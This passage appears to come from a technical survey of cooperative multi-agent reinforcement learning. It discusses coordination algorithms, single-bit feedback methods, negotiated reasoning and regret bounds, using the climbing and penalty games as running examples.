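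The rule as described fails when rewards are noisy, because any change in payoff can make a content agent discontent. *Distributed Learning in the Presence of Disturbances* (2016) proves a similar theorem for payoffs with independent random disturbances, again only in the limit. Related rules add two moods, hopeful and watchful, in which an agent waits another round before reacting to a change. According to *Improved Trial and Error Learning for Random Games* (2025), these moods let agents identify Nash equilibria.

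### Agents that see each other's actions

Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners observed their teammates' actions, which let them learn a value for every joint action, but they could still stay at (B, B). Wang and Sandholm solved this problem in *Reinforcement Learning to Play an Optimal Nash Equilibrium in Team Markov Games* (2002). Their algorithm, optimal adaptive learning, converges to an optimal equilibrium with probability 1 in any shared-reward game with finitely many states and actions.

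Each agent estimates the rewards and transitions and calculates a value for every joint action in every state. It replaces these values with a virtual game that gives a reward of 1 for the best joint actions and 0 for all others. In the climbing game, only (A, A) gives 1. Against a teammate that plays B, all three actions give 0, so the agent picks among them at random and sometimes plays A. To choose its reply, each agent draws a random sample of recent joint actions. If the teammate played A even once in that sample, A is the only best reply. With the true payoffs, A would be the best reply to a teammate that mixes A and B only if the teammate played A more than 73% or 77% of the time, depending on the agent.

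The virtual game for the penalty game gives a reward of 1 at both corners, so the agents also need a way to agree on one. If an agent's sample contains a best joint action and its teammates' actions did not vary, the agent repeats its own part of the most recent best joint action. Otherwise it picks at random among its best replies.

While the agents are still learning the game, estimation errors could make one of two equally good joint actions look worse. Wang and Sandholm therefore count every joint action within a small tolerance of the best as optimal. The tolerance shrinks to zero more slowly than the estimation error, so the virtual game eventually becomes correct. The agents must also keep exploring forever, but less and less often. The theorem does not give a rate of convergence.

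In *Learning to Coordinate Efficiently*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2011) proved that agents can learn to achieve a value close to the best in polynomial time in shared-reward games where they have only imperfect information about each other's play. Their method builds on R-MAX, a single-agent algorithm that treats insufficiently tried actions as if they gave the maximum reward. R-MAX is deterministic, so agents that run identical copies on the same information choose the same joint action without exchanging messages.

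### One bit per agent

Agents don't need to see each other's actions if they can exchange very short messages. *Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2025) gives a rule in which agents first play at random for a fixed number of rounds. After each round, every agent broadcasts a 1 with probability ξ^(1−u) and a 0 otherwise, where u is its payoff in that round and ξ is a small number. If everyone sends a 1, each agent adds one to the count for the action it just played. After these rounds, each agent commits to its action with the highest count.

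The probability that all n agents send a 1 is ξ^(n−W), so it is highest for the best joint action. In the climbing game with ξ = 10⁻⁶ and the first rescaling above, 1,000 random rounds give the row agent an expected count of about 58 for A, 6 for B and 1 for C. A mismatch that earns −30 almost never adds to any count, so it doesn't lower A's count.

The expected counts are proportional to the averages that the risk-seeking policy gradient uses, with λ = ln(1/ξ)/21. That gradient favours A for both agents when λ is above 0.126, so any ξ below about 0.07 should be small enough here, given enough rounds. Agents with a shared reward could calculate these weights from their own rewards without sending bits, so the messages matter mainly when payoffs differ between agents.

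Kiremitci and colleagues prove that expected regret, the total shortfall compared with playing the best joint action in every round, grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds T. The proof requires that the best joint action is unique and that ξ is small enough given the gap between the best and second-best totals. For the climbing game, ξ must be below about 10⁻⁵. Even with the most favourable ξ, the theorem prescribes about 215,000 exploration rounds out of a million, although the expected counts suggest that about a thousand would be enough.

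They also tested the rule of Marden and colleagues on a game with ten agents and two actions each. With the best ε they found between 10⁻⁵ and 0.5, the agents played the best joint action in a negligible share of 10¹⁰ steps, and their average total payoff was about 11% below the optimum.

*Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2026) extended the method to games with many states. All agents see the state, but each sees only its own actions and rewards. At the start of each exploration phase, every agent randomly picks a strategy, one action for each state, and follows it for many steps with small random deviations. It uses its rewards to estimate the value of this strategy and of its best reply to the other agents' strategies. If its strategy falls short of the best reply by more than a set tolerance, it sends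 a 0. Otherwise it sends a 1 with a probability that rises with the strategy's value.

With a tolerance of zero, only equilibria can collect counts. In the climbing game, this reduces the candidates from nine to two and raises the limit on ξ from about 10⁻⁵ to about 0.026.

The regret bound has the form

C₁ + C₂ log T + C₃εT,

where ε is now the rate of random deviations within a phase. The last term grows in proportion to time, so the agents may never play exactly optimally, but a smaller ε makes the loss smaller. The theorem also assumes that phases are long enough for accurate value estimates. In the penalty game, the two corners violate the requirement of a unique best equilibrium. The agents would count A and C about equally often and might commit to different corners. The paper notes that agents who can observe each other's actions can do without this requirement.

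The main drawback is the exploration time, which is absorbed into the constants. With three actions and ten states, each agent has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 strategies, so two agents have about 3.5 billion joint strategies. Random exploration tries the best joint strategy once every 3.5 billion phases on average. An agent only has to store counts for the strategies it has tried. The paper suggests restricting the set of strategies in practice, but this may exclude the best one.

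Both methods require reliable communication between every pair of agents. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (Kiremitci and Sayin, 2026) removes this requirement for games with one state. Agents communicate only with their current neighbours, over links that can appear and fail. Each agent passes on a table of everyone's bits from the last m phases, labelled by phase. It merges the tables it receives, treats conflicting entries as missing, and takes a majority vote over successive versions to decide whether everyone sent a 1. If the network of n agents stays connected, m = n − 1 phases are enough for a bit to reach everyone, so a table of 90 entries is enough for ten agents. The regret bound has the same form as before.

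### Negotiated reasoning

*Negotiated Reasoning* focuses on what each agent assumes about its teammates and distinguishes two ways relative overgeneralization can arise. During training, an agent may learn a poor policy because it models its teammates by their past or exploratory behaviour instead of their part in the best joint policy. During execution, the team may lose reward because agents choose actions without knowing each other's choices. For example, agents in the penalty game may know that both corners are equally good and still choose different ones.

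The paper's condition for avoiding both problems is consistent reasoning. During training, each agent must model its teammates as following the optimal joint policy, and during execution, its model of them must match what they actually do.

To meet this condition, the agents start with a set of candidate joint actions and revise it over many rounds. In each round, an agent changes only its own part of every candidate, using Stein variational gradient descent, which moves candidates towards higher values while pushing them apart so that they don't all become the same. The agents have a fixed order, and each takes into account the choices of those before it. The candidates converge to a softmax distribution over joint actions. As the temperature falls towards zero, only the best joint actions keep any probability, and each agent carries out its part of the same candidate.

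The paper proves that alternating this negotiation with exact evaluation of the joint policy converges to the optimal joint policy. The proof assumes a known model of the environment and a finite set of joint actions, although the negotiation follows gradients through continuous actions.

The practical algorithm replaces the rounds of negotiation with one pass through each agent's neural network and learns the joint values from samples. The convergence theorem does not cover these approximations. Each network takes the full state and the random inputs of the agents before it, so the agents have to share random numbers when they act. Agents with different observations or no communication would need another way to stay consistent.

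The evidence for the neural version is therefore experimental. In one test, three agents choose numbers between −10 and 10. The reward has a broad hill with a peak of 0 and a narrower hill with a peak of 10. In another, called Particle Gather, two particles must reach a landmark at the same time, and separate agents control each particle's horizontal and vertical movement. The table shows average returns.

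| Method | High hill, width 3 | Width 2 | Width 1.5 | Particle Gather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated reasoning | 9.60 | 9.64 | 9.71 | 4.76 |
| Lenient deep learning | 9.54 | 1.63 | −0.07 | −0.75 |
| Multiagent soft Q-learning | 8.92 | −0.58 | −0.34 | −0.54 |
| MADDPG | 2.08 | −0.66 | −0.64 | 0.00 |

Lenient learning matched negotiated reasoning when the high hill was wide, but usually missed the hill when it was narrower. The tests involve at most four agents, so they don't show how well the method works with large teams.

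### Why the number of joint actions drives the cost

Algorithms that are optimistic about the unknown have regret bounds for a single agent. *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents* (2022) gives the standard one as roughly

D S √(A T),

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, T the number of steps, and D a measure of how long it takes to get from one state to another. A central planner can apply such an algorithm to a whole team by treating each joint action as one action, but A then becomes the number of joint actions. For a fixed average regret per step, T must grow in proportion to A. A planner for ten agents with five actions each therefore needs about two million times as many steps as a single agent with five actions, if S and D stay the same.

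Much better bounds exist for agents that "cooperate" in a different sense. In the same paper, many agents learn in the same environment and pool their observations, and the bound on their combined regret is lower than the sum of their separate bounds. *Randomized Exploration in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaces the bonus with random sampling of plausible value estimates. For M agents over K episodes of H steps, its bound is, up to logarithmic factors,

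dH² (dM√γ + √(dMK)),

where d is the number of features that describe a state and action, and γ controls how rarely the agents share data. If they share constantly, the first term vanishes, and four times as many agents halve the average regret per agent and episode.

These bounds avoid the exponential growth because each agent's reward depends on its own state and action, so adding agents gives more data about the same small problem. *Cooperative Online Learning in Stochastic and Adversarial MDPs* (2022) likewise gives bounds in terms of the number of states and the number of actions available to one agent. None of these results covers the climbing game, where an agent's reward for A depends on its teammate's action.

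Without further assumptions, any algorithm must search the joint actions to find the best equilibrium. If one joint action gives a reward of 1 and all others give 0, each failed attempt rules out only the action tried, so even a planner that never repeats itself must try about half of them on average. Finding some equilibrium, not necessarily the best, can be much easier. For policy gradients on shared-reward games, the bound grows with the sum of the agents' action counts instead of their product.

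This advantage depends on the shared reward. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) studies games with many states where each agent has its own reward and learns without communicating. Under a standard kind of assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm lets such agents reach even an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker concept than a Nash equilibrium.

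In shared-reward games, finding the best joint action requires learning fewer values when the reward has a known structure. If the reward for ten agents with five actions each is a sum of terms for pairs of agents, a planner has to learn at most 45 × 25 = 1,125 values per state instead of 9.8 million. These values are guaranteed to be enough only if the reward has the assumed structure. The pairwise version of Pareto Actor-Critic relied on this assumption in the three-agent climbing game, where it did not hold.
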